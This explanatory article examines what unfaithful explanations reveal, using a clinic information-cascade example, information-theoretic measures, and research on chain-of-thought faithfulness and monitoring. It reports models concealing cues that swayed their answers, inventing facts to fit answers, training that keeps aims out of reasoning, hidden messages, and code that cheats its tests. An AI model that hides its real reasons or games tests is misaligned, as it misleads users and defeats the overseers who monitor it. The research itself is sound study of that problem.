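# What an unfaithful explanation can still tell you about a decision

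## Background: why a false account of a decision may still carry information

An explanation of a decision is unfaithful when the reasons it gives are not what produced the decision. Psychologists have documented such explanations in people for decades, and computer scientists have more recently found them in language models, AI systems that generate text, including reasons for their answers. Much of this research is about how far an explanation misrepresents the agent, the person or system that made the decision. An unfaithful explanation may still be informative, because an agent that is wrong about why it acted can be right about much else.

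Suppose three clinics decide in turn whether to buy a new blood-pressure monitor. Each runs a short trial and can see whether the earlier clinics bought the monitor, but not how their trials went. The first two buy it, which convinces the third clinic's manager to buy it even if her own trial goes badly. Her trial goes well, and she writes in her report that this is why the clinic is buying the monitor. The trial did go well, but the result made no difference to her decision. The report would therefore mislead anyone who wants to know how she makes purchasing decisions. But a fourth clinic that only wants to know whether the monitor works can learn a trial result from the report that it could not have inferred from the purchase.

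### Faithful, post-hoc and informative explanations

The decision (D in formulas) is what the agent chose or answered, not including the reasons for it. In the example, it is the purchase. The explanation, or rationale (R), is the set of reasons the agent states. The evidence (E) is what the agent has seen that bears on the right answer. For the manager, this includes her own trial and the two earlier purchases.

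An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what caused the decision. The manager's explanation is unfaithful because a bad trial would have led to the same purchase. Faithfulness differs from plausibility. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that a fluent, persuasive explanation can still fail to capture the computations that influenced a model's output.

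Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, define faithfulness more strictly for language models. They apply it to the chain of thought, the text that a model writes on the way to its answer, which readers often take for an explanation of that answer. A faithful chain of thought must meet four conditions. Each step must matter causally, so that replacing a statement with its negation would change the answer. The conclusion must depend on the reasoning, and not on some factor outside it. The text must disclose every critical cause, and the reasoning must meet proper standards, such as those of logic. The last condition fits poorly with the others, because an agent can reason badly and still report accurately what led to its decision. Barez and colleagues concede this but still treat all four conditions as necessary. They accept an idealised causal model of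 the process in place of a record of every internal computation.

A post-hoc explanation is one that the agent composes after settling on the decision. It can still be faithful. For example, a judge who votes on a case and writes her opinion a month later may describe exactly what persuaded her. An explanation composed before the decision can be unfaithful if the agent reaches the decision by another route. Experiments in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) suggest that being post-hoc and being unfaithful are also distinct in language models, where signs of each tend to appear on different questions.

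An unfaithful explanation isn't necessarily a lie. *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization* (2021) reviews psychological studies showing that people make up reasons for their past actions and sincerely believe them. Barez and colleagues, drawing on the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, mention a shopper who lists sensible reasons for choosing a product when cues in the surroundings influenced the choice. A cue here is something that influences a decision without being a good reason for it.

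An explanation is informative if a reader who weighs it correctly would change their probabilities about something they want to know. A reader weighs it correctly by considering how likely the agent was to write the same thing if the facts had been different. If the manager would have praised the trial whatever its result, the fourth clinic learns nothing about the monitor from her report, but if she would have admitted a bad trial or kept quiet about it, her praise is good evidence that the trial went well.

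Whether the reasons caused the decision is therefore a separate question from what a reader can learn from them. If the manager had written that she bought the monitor because two other clinics had, her explanation would have been faithful, but the fourth clinic would have learned nothing new about the monitor from it.

The blogger Nostalgebraist (2024), in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, shows that whether a language model's chain of thought (CoT) caused its answer is a separate question from whether it accurately describes how the model reached that answer. When a question is very easy, a model may settle the answer before it writes any reasoning, so the chain of thought and the answer both report the same earlier process. Altering the text might then leave the answer unchanged, which means the text did not cause the answer, but it may still accurately describe the process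 that did. The reverse can also happen, when the answer depends on a message hidden in the wording and the argument that a human reader sees plays no part.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) formalizes a similar point by calling a chain of thought "sufficient" if knowing it reduces uncertainty about the answer, and "necessary" if the model uses it to reach the answer. Neither property implies the other, so a text can correlate with an answer without causing it. A text can also correlate with something other than the answer. The manager's report had no causal role in her purchase, but it correlates with the quality of the monitor, which is what the fourth clinic cares about.

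### What a reader may want to learn

Readers turn to explanations for at least four things:

- the right answer, such as whether the monitor works or whether a diagnosis is correct;
- the agent's competence, such as whether the manager knows how to test a monitor;
- the agent's other decisions, such as whether she would buy a thermometer that did badly in her trial;
- what moved the agent, which in her case was the behaviour of two other clinics.

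One explanation can serve some of these purposes and fail at others. The manager's report helps a reader find the right answer, as explained above. If she adds how many patients she tested and which reference instrument she used, a reader can also judge whether she ran a competent trial, even though the trial did not affect her decision. However, the report is false about her reasons, and it is a poor guide to what she will do in other cases. A reader who believes it will expect her to reject a thermometer that fails its trial, but she will buy it if enough of her neighbours have.

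If she had written that she was following the other two clinics, her explanation would have been useful for different things. Her readers would know what motivated her and could predict her next purchase fairly well, but they would learn nothing from her about the monitor and little about her skill in testing one. A single verdict on whether an explanation is "useful", or a single score for faithfulness, hides these differences.

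### How an information cascade hides evidence

The third purchase revealed so little because the clinics had entered an information cascade, in which each agent copies earlier decisions regardless of its own evidence. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews three decades of economic theory on cascades and presents a simple model. Agents choose in sequence whether to adopt or reject something. Each has a private signal about which choice is right and sees the earlier choices but not the earlier signals.

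Suppose the monitor is equally likely to be good or bad, and each clinic's trial gives the right verdict 70% of the time. A good monitor then passes a trial with probability 0.7 and a bad one with probability 0.3. The likelihood ratio of an observation is how many times as probable it is if a claim is true as if the claim is false. For the claim that the monitor is good, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3 = 7/3. An observation with a ratio of 1 is no evidence either way. The ratio for a fail is 3/7, so one pass and one fail cancel exactly. Suppose also that a clinic follows its own trial when its evidence balances in this way.

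The first clinic has only its own trial to go on, and it buys if the monitor passes. The second clinic sees the purchase and infers the pass. If its own trial is also a pass, it buys. If its own trial fails, the evidence balances, and the clinic follows its trial and declines. If both clinics buy, the third can therefore infer two passes, which make the odds 49 to 9 that the monitor is good, and it then adds its own result.

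| Third clinic's own trial | Odds that the monitor is good | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trial | 49 to 9 | 84% | |
| Fail | 7 to 3 | 70% | Buy |
| Pass | 343 to 27 | 93% | Buy |

The third clinic buys whatever its trial shows, so an observer who sees only the purchase cannot infer the result. The fourth clinic therefore starts at 84%, as the third did, and it too buys whatever its trial shows, as does every clinic after it. Each clinic acts sensibly on what it can see, but from the third onwards the trials add nothing to what the others know.

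The line of clinics may also settle on the wrong choice. If the first two trials disagree, they cancel, and the third clinic starts afresh. If they agree, a cascade begins. They agree on the right verdict with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and on the wrong one with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so 9 in 58 cascades, or about 16%, go the wrong way. In the model of Bikhchandani and colleagues, an agent whose evidence is balanced tosses a coin instead of following its own signal, and their formula gives about 25% wrong cascades for tests of this accuracy. The share is higher because the second clinic may now buy after a failed trial, and later clinics can't tell that the trial failed. If clinics could see one another's trial results as well as their choices, the results would accumulate and late clinics would almost surely choose correctly.

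The third manager's report supplies one such signal. If the fourth clinic can trust her statement that her trial succeeded, its probability that the monitor is good rises from 84% to 93%. If her trial had failed and she had reported it, the probability would have fallen to 70%. After a failed trial of its own, the fourth clinic would then have had evenly balanced evidence and declined to buy, ending the copying. If she had truthfully said that she was following the first two clinics, the probability would have stayed at 84%. The fourth clinic needs a dependable account of her trial, but a manager who buys after a failed trial has some motive to omit the failure or report it as a success.

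Cascades of this kind may now form among large language models (LLMs). *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) concerns systems in which one model's decision becomes an input to others, so early choices can reinforce themselves. Language models commonly write a chain of thought along with their answers, which gives later models something to read besides the decision.

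### The dispute over unfaithful explanations

Researchers disagree about how much weight a reader should put on a model's chain of thought. Barez and colleagues hold that a chain of thought is not enough to explain a model's output without further verification, a position that dates back to *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025), the first version of their paper. They worry most about misplaced trust. By their count, 217 of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought built methods or safety arguments that would fail if the text did not reflect the model's actual computation. They want researchers to keep using chain of thought for communication and monitoring, but to test it before relying on it as an explanation. They consider some kinds of unfaithfulness actively misleading and others compatible with a useful though incomplete account.

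In August 2025, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an organisation that assesses the risks of new AI models, published a post titled "CoT may be highly informative despite 'unfaithfulness'". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), monitoring the chain of thought (CoT) may be a promising way to detect AI systems that are reasoning about complex harmful actions. For that purpose, the text only has to contain enough to reveal the harmful reasoning, not a full account of the computation.

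Barez and colleagues, citing METR, also discuss the argument that a reasonable explanation of a correct answer can be valuable even if the model reached the answer another way. In their example, a medical model reaches the right diagnosis by copying the answer from similar cases in its training data, then explains the diagnosis from textbook knowledge. A doctor can verify the diagnosis by checking the textbook reasoning against the patient. They reply that the doctor may come to trust the model too much, and that the explanation may hide systematic errors that only an examination of the actual computation would reveal. The argument and the reply can both be true of the same explanation, since the argument concerns the right answer for this patient and the reply concerns how the model reached that answer and how it will diagnose the next patient.

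Other critics think the standard of faithfulness is too strict. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to experiments that count a chain of thought as unfaithful merely because it omits an influence on the answer. Nostalgebraist similarly argues that a serious decision can depend on many factors, and nobody expects people to list them all.

Barez and colleagues answer that there is good reason to ask more of models than of people. In critical fields, others can check a person's account against documents and licences, whereas users often accept a chain of thought without checking it. Training can teach a model, deliberately or by accident, to keep its aims out of the text, which does not normally happen to people. Researchers may also examine a model's internal activity in ways that law and morality forbid with a human mind. These are strong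 reasons to hold the text to a high standard as an account of what caused the model's decision. They are less decisive for the doctor, who wants to know whether the diagnosis is right. For her, the value of the textbook explanation depends on how often the model would write an equally convincing one for a wrong diagnosis.

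## Measuring what an explanation adds to the decision alone

The doctor has already seen the diagnosis when she reads the model's explanation, and the fourth clinic already knows that the third one bought the monitor. The useful part of an explanation is therefore whatever a reader can learn from it that the decision has not already given away. Information theory, the mathematical study of communication and uncertainty, has a quantity for this called conditional mutual information. Here it is the average amount by which reading the reasons reduces a reader's uncertainty about the agent's evidence, when the reader already knows the decision:

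I(E;R|D) = H(E|D) − H(E|D,R)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, a toss of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has about 0.47 bits, and a certain outcome has none. H(E|D) is the uncertainty about the evidence that remains after learning the decision, and H(E|D,R) is what remains after also reading the reasons. The difference is never negative, and it is zero when an agent that made this decision would have been just as likely to write the same reasons whatever evidence it had.

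An explanation adds only information that the reader didn't already have, whether from the decision or from earlier knowledge. Someone who watched the third clinic's trial learns nothing about it from the manager's report, however honest she is. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025), a mathematical study of explanations of machine-learning models, finds that the same explanation can be informative or uninformative depending on prior knowledge. The fourth clinic knows about all three purchases, so the calculations below take them as given.

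The fourth clinic wants to know how good the monitor is, and the trial matters to it only as evidence of that. If the monitor's quality affects the report only through what the manager has seen, the report can't add more information about the monitor than it adds about her evidence. I(E;R|D) is therefore an upper bound on what a reader can learn about the world from an explanation beyond what the decision reveals.

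Reasons can add information even when the agent states a precise probability along with its decision. In *Tell Me Why*, Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues (2025) model a forecaster's belief as a sum of pieces of evidence, some of which other forecasters also hold. A reader who sees only the totals can't tell the shared pieces from the new ones, and so can't combine the forecasts properly. Reasons help by showing which pieces went into each total.

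### Three ways in which reasons and decisions can arise

Whether I(E;R|D) is zero depends on how the agent produced its explanation. Three simple causal diagrams, with arrows running from cause to effect, cover many of the cases.

| Diagram | What the agent does | Do the reasons cause the decision? | Can the reasons add information about the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| E → R → D | Draws reasons from its evidence and decides on them | Yes | Yes |
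| D ← E → R | Decides by one route and reports its evidence by another | No | Yes |
| E → D → R | Decides, then makes up reasons to fit the decision | No | No |

In E → R → D, the reasons contain everything the decision reflects, and usually more. Suppose a bank officer scores a loan application on income, debts and repayment history, and refuses it because the total is too low. Many combinations of scores lead to a refusal, so an applicant who reads the three scores learns which one led to theirs. If the officer writes only that the total was too low, the explanation is still faithful, but it adds nothing for anyone who knows how the bank decides.

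The third clinic's manager fits D ← E → R. The earlier purchases determined her decision, but the content of her report came from her own trial. The report is unfaithful but informative, because the trial influenced it through a path that bypasses the decision.

In E → D → R, the evidence can affect the reasons only through the decision. For example, the clinic's press officer might write the public justification for buying the monitor, knowing about the purchase but nothing about the trial. He may write that the monitor performed well, and this may be true. But he would have written the same if the clinic had bought it after a failed trial, so his readers learn nothing about the trial beyond what the purchase shows. The decision screens off his explanation from the evidence. This follows from the data processing inequality, by which processing a message cannot increase the information it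 contains about its source.

A test of whether the reasons caused the decision gives the same result for the manager and the press officer, even though only her text is evidence about the trial. The "completeness" condition in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* doesn't distinguish them either, because it addresses a different question. A chain of thought is complete if the prompt gives almost no further information about the answer once the text is known, or I(E;D|R) ≈ 0 in the notation used here. Swapping the reasons and the decision in this formula gives I(E;R|D). If a hint in the prompt sways a model's answer without appearing in its text, the text is incomplete, but it may still contain many accurate observations from the rest of the prompt.

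### Working through the third clinic's report

In the clinic example, invented reasons quickly reduce the information available. The probability that the monitor is good is 0.845 after the first two purchases, and the third purchase doesn't change it because its likelihood ratio is 1. The fourth clinic then thinks there is a 64% chance that the third clinic's trial was positive.

The manager then writes "my test was positive". Suppose that managers with a positive test always report it, and that managers with a negative one claim a positive result with probability f, the fabrication rate, and otherwise admit the truth. If the monitor is good, the test is positive with probability 0.7, and the remaining 0.3 of cases produce the same sentence with probability f. The sentence therefore appears with probability 0.7 + 0.3f. If the monitor is bad, it appears with probability 0.3 + 0.7f. The likelihood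 ratio is

(0.7 + 0.3f) / (0.3 + 0.7f).

| Fabrication rate f | Likelihood ratio of "my test was positive" | Probability that the monitor is good after reading it | Probability after an admitted negative test | I(E;R\|D) about the test, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.33 | 0.927 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 1.31 | 0.877 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.845 | Never occurs | 0 |

When f is 0, the report is as informative as the test result, and the manager fits D ← E → R exactly. When f is 1, everyone who buys claims a positive test, and her report is no more informative than the press officer's. Values of f between 0 and 1 give a mixture of these two cases. A higher f makes admitted negative tests rarer, but each one still gives 0.70 as long as f is below 1, because only managers with a negative test ever admit one.

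The same arithmetic applies to decisions. In the coin-tossing version of the model that Bikhchandani and colleagues use, a second agent that has seen one adoption also adopts half the time when its own signal is negative. Its adoption has a likelihood ratio of 0.85/0.65, or 1.31, the same as the manager's sentence when f is 0.5.

An experimenter could check whether the manager's explanation is faithful by flipping her test result from positive to negative and seeing whether she still buys. She does at every fabrication rate, so the explanation fails the check in all three rows of the table, even though the information in it ranges from 0.94 bits to none. The experimenter could distinguish the rows by watching her report instead of her purchase. After the flip, her report always changes if f is 0, changes half the time if f is 0.5, and never changes if f is 1. A reader who wants to learn about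 the evidence therefore needs to know how the reasons respond to it, not how the decision does.

Someone who can't run the experiment may still be able to estimate f from many similar reports. Among clinics in the third one's position, 64% should have positive tests. If 64% of their managers claim one, few can be inventing results. If 82% do, about half of those with negative tests are probably inventing them. The estimate is reliable only if the assumed accuracy of the tests is right.

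The faithful explanation, "I followed the others", leaves the probability at 0.845 if the manager would have written it whatever her test showed. A reader can learn about her test from it only if managers' choice to give this explanation depends on their test results. If managers credit the others only after a negative test and mention their own test otherwise, the explanation reveals the negative result, and the probability drops to 0.70.

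### What a reader with limited time can gain

The data processing inequality assumes an ideal reader, who has already drawn every conclusion that follows from what they know. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) show how strong this assumption is in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. They prove that an explanation generated from only a model's input and prediction can't improve the decisions of an ideal reader who has both. The proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which implies that a processed version of a signal is never more useful than the signal itself. The result holds whether or not the explanation is faithful.

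It does not apply to the fourth clinic, which never saw the third clinic's test. It also doesn't settle whether an explanation adds anything for a language model's user. The user may have the same question as the model, but the model learned facts in training that the user may not know, and its explanation can supply them.

An explanation may still help a real reader who already has all the information that went into it. Suppose someone asks an agent whether 8,051 is prime. The agent guesses that it is not and, when asked why, looks for factors and finds that 8,051 = 83 × 97. An ideal reader would have known this from the question, but an ordinary reader would have to try 23 primes in turn to find the factor 83. With the explanation, the ordinary reader only has to check the multiplication, which takes under a minute. The explanation is post-hoc and played no part in the guess, but it lets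 the reader be sure that the guess was right.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a formal account of this kind of gain. They start from a set V of prediction rules that a reader is able to apply. The reader's uncertainty about a quantity Y, given a text X, is the lowest average surprise that any rule in V can achieve:

H_V(Y|X) = the minimum, over rules f in V, of the average of −log f[X](Y).

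Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the rule gave to what turned out to be true. The usable information, or V-information, is the reduction in this uncertainty that comes from having the text:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X),

where ∅ stands for having no text. If V contains every possible rule, this is the ordinary mutual information of an ideal reader. With a smaller V, processing can increase it. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. In principle it contains all the information in the original, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but people can use almost none of it until someone does.

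Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024), which applies usable information to testing datasets, says there is no violation, because processing creates no information and only makes existing information more usable. The disagreement is about wording. The inequality holds for the information available to an ideal reader and fails for the information that a limited reader can use. The factorisation adds nothing for the ideal reader but settles the question for the limited one.

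A limited reader gains more from an explanation when a false argument would fail the reader's check. A wrong factorisation fails at once, so how often the agent fabricates hardly matters. The textbook reasoning that the doctor reads is harder to check, and an agent that keeps trying may eventually produce a convincing argument for a wrong diagnosis.

People may also benefit from an explanation for reasons that have little to do with its content. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people used an AI system to help judge whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Highlighting the words that had influenced the system's prediction raised their accuracy by about 10 percentage points, and highlighting random words raised it by about 7, with overlapping margins of error. Random highlights contain no information about the review, so much of the gain may have come from something else,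 such as closer reading. Comparing readers with and without an explanation therefore can't by itself show that they learned anything from its content.

### When reading the reasons makes a reader worse off

On average, an explanation can't hurt a reader who weighs reasons correctly, because that reader can always ignore it. Xu and colleagues' definition requires that V always allow the reader to disregard the text, so usable information is never negative. In the clinic example with f at 0.5, 82% of reports raise the fourth clinic's probability to 0.877 and 18% lower it to 0.70. The average is 0.845, the same as the probability before the report.

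More information does not always improve decisions, though. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, study monitors, which are language models that read another model's chain of thought to detect problems such as code written to cheat its tests. The monitor sees the prompt and the chain of thought but not the final output. For an ideal monitor, they prove that reading the chain of thought raises accuracy by at least zero and at most

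√(2 × I(Y;Z|X)),

where Y is the property the monitor is looking for, Z the chain of thought and X the prompt. If the text contains no information about Y beyond the prompt, it can't help. If it does contain some, the formula gives a maximum and does not guarantee any gain.

In the clinic example, the gain is far below the maximum. An honest report contains about 0.06 bits of information about whether the monitor is good, so the formula's upper limit on the rise in the fourth clinic's accuracy is 30 percentage points. But a reader who has to say "good" or "bad" says "good" after either report, because 0.927 and 0.70 are both above one half. The reader is right 84.5% of the time with or without the report.

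Anwar and colleagues also show that a chain of thought can help a monitor only if it contains information about the output, but that this isn't enough. For example, it can reveal a lot about a program's structure but nothing about whether the program cheats. They note that a post-hoc explanation, or a text that merely quotes the output, can also contain such information, so a text can meet the requirement without having caused the output.

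The report starts to matter when the reader's choice depends on the difference between 0.845 and 0.927. Suppose a hospital group gains one unit of money from buying a good monitor and loses nine from buying a bad one. It should buy only if the probability that the monitor is good is above 0.9. Without the manager's report, the group declines and gains nothing. If f is 0, it buys after a claimed positive test and gains 0.17 units per report, averaged over all reports, including those after which it declines. If f is 0.5 and the group knows it, a claimed positive test raises the probability only to 0.877, so the group declines and again gains nothing.

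A group that assumes a fabrication rate of 0 when the true rate is 0.5 assigns a probability of 0.927 when it should assign 0.877. It buys and loses an average of 0.19 units per report, which is worse than if it had never read the reports. If every manager fabricates, a group that trusts them all loses 0.55. Too much suspicion does less harm here, because a group that wrongly assumes every claim is worthless only forgoes the 0.17 it could have gained from honest managers. With other stakes, too much trust could do less harm, for example where failing to buy a good monitor leads to deaths.

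A credulous reader's mistake is close to what Anwar and colleagues call an information gap, which arises when a monitor misunderstands how the other model's text relates to its output. They distinguish this from elicitation error, in which the monitor would misjudge the property even if it knew the output. They expect elicitation error to be the bigger problem for current language models, which have little ability to hide messages in their reasoning. Their examples of elicitation error include monitors distracted by misleading rationalizations.

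Experiments with people show that explanations can fail to help or even do harm. Guo and colleagues cite an analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, which found that explanations did not significantly improve the decisions. They also reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether product reviews were positive or negative. Explanations made almost no difference for book reviews, and for beer reviews, arguments for both answers lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points. Guo and colleagues point out that these explanations added little to what participants could already work out, so a pilot without explanations would have predicted the result.

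### Subtracting what the explanation gives away

Researchers trying to score written explanations automatically ran into a related problem called label leakage. Early scores measured how well a reader could predict the agent's answer when given the explanation. They therefore rewarded empty explanations such as "the answer is B because B is correct," which lets the reader predict the answer perfectly but adds nothing to it.

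In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed one of the first corrections for explanations that give away the answer. A language model acts as the reader and predicts another model's answer from the question alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. An explanation counts as leaking if the reader can predict the answer from it alone. The score, LAS, is the increase in accuracy from adding the explanation to the question, calculated separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and then averaged with equal weight. Hase and colleagues estimated that explanations written by people leaked the answer about 85% of the time for commonsense questions and about 97% of the time for questions about whether one sentence follows from another.

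They also compared explanations that a model wrote from the question alone with explanations that it wrote to support a given answer. The second kind scored higher on both datasets, so arguing for a given answer did not make the explanations less useful to readers trying to predict it. Three of the researchers checked the method by taking the reader's place for 600 examples, and their scores agreed moderately with the automatic ones. Ratings by paid raters did not track LAS, and the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the answer.

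LAS depends only on whether the reader's guess is right, so it misses any change in confidence that leaves the guess the same, like the one the manager's report produces. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) replaces accuracy with usable information. It compares each explanation with a vacuous one, B, that only restates the question and answer as a sentence. For the question of where to keep mushrooms fresh, B is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." The REV score estimates I(Y;R|B), the information that the explanation R gives about the answer Y beyond what B gives.

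In their experiments, a model that answered first and explained afterwards scored higher than one that explained first, on all four datasets.

| Dataset | Explanation written after the answer | Explanation written before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| ECQA (commonsense questions) | 0.584 | 0.560 |
| CoS-E (commonsense questions) | 0.231 | 0.120 |
| QuaRTz (questions about cause and quantity) | 1.345 | 1.017 |
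| e-SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 0.0055 | 0.0047 |

The comparison is weaker evidence for post-hoc explanations than it seems. When the explanation came first, the researchers made the model choose the most likely of the listed answers instead of writing one freely, which they expected to loosen the link between explanation and answer. A high score also gives little indication of whether the answer is right. GPT-3 and LaMDA answered 77% and 59% of a set of commonsense questions correctly, yet their chains of thought had similar average scores of 0.92 and 0.99. Within each model, scores for right and wrong answers were similar. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that REV can give a high score to an explanation that supports a wrong answer well, and that it does not check whether the explanation's claims are true.

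A deeper problem with the formula is that B contains the answer. An ideal reader who has B can learn nothing more about the answer from any explanation, so I(Y;R|B) is always zero. Any positive score comes from the limits of the language model used as the reader. Conditioning on the decision makes sense when measuring what an explanation reveals about the evidence, as in I(E;R|D), but it leaves nothing to measure when the quantity of interest is the decision itself.

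Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, showed this in practice and proposed a replacement score. For yes-or-no questions that require several facts to answer, they compared a list of the relevant facts with versions that leaked the answer. A good score should be about the same whether or not the answer is attached to the facts, and much lower for an explanation that contains only the answer.

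| Score | Relevant facts | Facts with the answer added | Question and answer restated | Answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAS | 0.024 | Undefined | 0.131 | Undefined |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |

REV was highest for the bare answer and lowest for the useful facts. LAS was undefined wherever every explanation leaked the answer, because it had no non-leaking group to average. RORA avoids both problems by removing the leak from the explanation. A small language model, too simple to follow an argument, first finds the words that let it guess the answer. A second model rewrites those words to fit each possible answer, and the scoring model learns to ignore whatever changes between versions. RORA then measures how much the rest of the explanation helps in predicting the correct answer. It ranked explanations from four language models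 in the same order as human judges did, whereas REV ranked the judges' lowest-rated model first.

RORA still measures support for an answer, and an invented fact can support an answer as well as a true one. If the third manager's claim of a positive test were an explanation in such a dataset, its score would depend on how strongly the claim supports buying, not on the fabrication rate.

More recent work avoids leakage by changing what the reader has to predict. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, show the reader the model's answer to one question, with or without its explanation, and ask how the model will answer a slightly different question. Since the reader sees the original answer in both conditions, an explanation that only repeats it doesn't improve the reader's accuracy. Across 18 models, explanations closed between 11% and 36.5% of the gap between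 the reader's accuracy without them and perfect accuracy.

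## Finding out how the explanation was produced

Mayne and colleagues' scores show that explanations can help a reader predict what a model will do, but they don't show how the model came to write those explanations. Researchers have four main tests for finding that out. The table lists them in a sensible order to run, starting with those that only require asking questions.

| Test | What the tester needs | What it can show |
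|---|---|---|
| Add or remove a cue | A way to ask the same question twice | Whether the explanation mentions one known influence |
| Reverse the question | Pairs of questions whose answers must differ, and many answers to each | Whether the stated facts change to suit the answer |
| Cut or alter the reasoning | A way to edit the text and make the model answer from it | Whether the answer depends on the text |
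| Read the internal state | Access to the model's internal activity | Whether the answer was predictable before the reasoning began |

### Adding or removing a cue

The tester asks a model a question, then asks it again with a suggested answer in the prompt. If the model switches to the suggested answer, the tester checks whether its explanation mentions the suggestion. A tester could run the same test on the third clinic's manager by hiding the two earlier purchases from her after a failed trial. If she then declines the monitor, the purchases had determined her decision, whatever her report said.

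Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this method for language models in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, as Barez and colleagues describe it, the correct multiple-choice option always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that letter on the next question even when it was wrong, and wrote detailed reasoning to support it. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks, and the explanations never mentioned the pattern.

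In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran the test on two reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. They used six kinds of cue, including a user's suggestion, a visual pattern and an answer placed in the question's metadata. When a cue changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue's influence about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

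Later results vary widely. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used the same six kinds of cue on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In the 10,276 cases where a cue changed the answer, the share in which the model acknowledged the cue ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Three methods of classifying the same cases also gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

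A user who sees only the final answer is much less likely to learn about the cue. A keyword search found acknowledgements of it in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only about 28.6% of their final answers. Young takes this to mean that the models suppress the acknowledgement, though a final answer that summarises the reasoning would leave out many things for other reasons.

The cue test covers only influences the tester thought of. As Barez and colleagues point out, a model that always mentions the planted cue may still omit other causes or include steps that did not affect its decision.

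### Do cue tests overstate unfaithfulness?

Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, repeated the cue test on three small models and found that at least 80% of the relevant explanations did not mention the cue. They argue that many of these explanations are incomplete rather than false. A model's computation happens in many parts at once, so any short text must leave some of it out.

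To support this, they applied other tests to the explanations that had failed. Replacing the explanation with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one. For one of the models, making it unlearn a single reasoning step changed the answer for at least half of the explanations to which they could apply this method. If the explanations had no connection with the decision, these changes should not have affected the answer.

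They also found that a model that omits the cue once may mention it on another attempt. When the cue attributed the suggested answer to a Stanford professor, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50%. Extra attempts made little difference for cues hidden in metadata or in a visual pattern.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the chance of at least one success never falls with more attempts. If a model mentioned the professor in only 13% of its explanations, 16 independent attempts would include at least one mention 89% of the time. The 90% figure shows that the model can mention the cue, but a reader usually gets one explanation, which in this example would mention it only 13% of the time.

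The counts are also uncertain. The language model used to judge whether explanations mentioned the cue found only 31% of the mentions, and only 36% of those it reported were real. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the first two checks on explanations that did not contain the cue's words, and their findings held.

Their objection refutes the claim that an explanation which omits a cue has nothing to do with the decision, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to know about the cue. If a bank's explanation of a refused loan describes the applicant's debts accurately and leaves out her postcode, it may summarize most of the process correctly, but she still can't tell that the postcode counted.

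### Reversing the question

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful explanations without planting any cue. They asked models whether Lota in Chile has a larger area than Buffalo in New York and, separately, whether Buffalo has a larger area than Lota. A model that answers yes to both questions must be wrong on one of them, and a tester can compare the two explanations to see what changed.

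They built 7,400 pairs of such questions about places, films, books and people, and collected ten answers to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points;
- across similar questions, its answers leaned towards yes or towards no by at least 5%;
- on the question that it did worse on, the right answer went against that lean.

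| Model | Share of pairs counted as unfaithful |
|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 19.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking | 16.3% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 7.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a short thinking budget | 3.2% |

When Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a much larger thinking budget, its count rose to 551 pairs, or about 7%. It made up reasons to say yes or no to some questions that it had previously declined to answer for lack of information.

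Arcuschin and colleagues then read the explanations for 227 of the pairs. In most models, the most common pattern was to change the facts to fit the answer. For example, a model gave release dates for the same film that ranged from 1987 to 2013. In other pairs, the model changed its standard of comparison, using the area of the city proper when it argued that a city was smaller and a larger measurement when it argued that the city was larger. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking instead usually gave the same reasoning both times but failed to reverse its yes-or-no answer.

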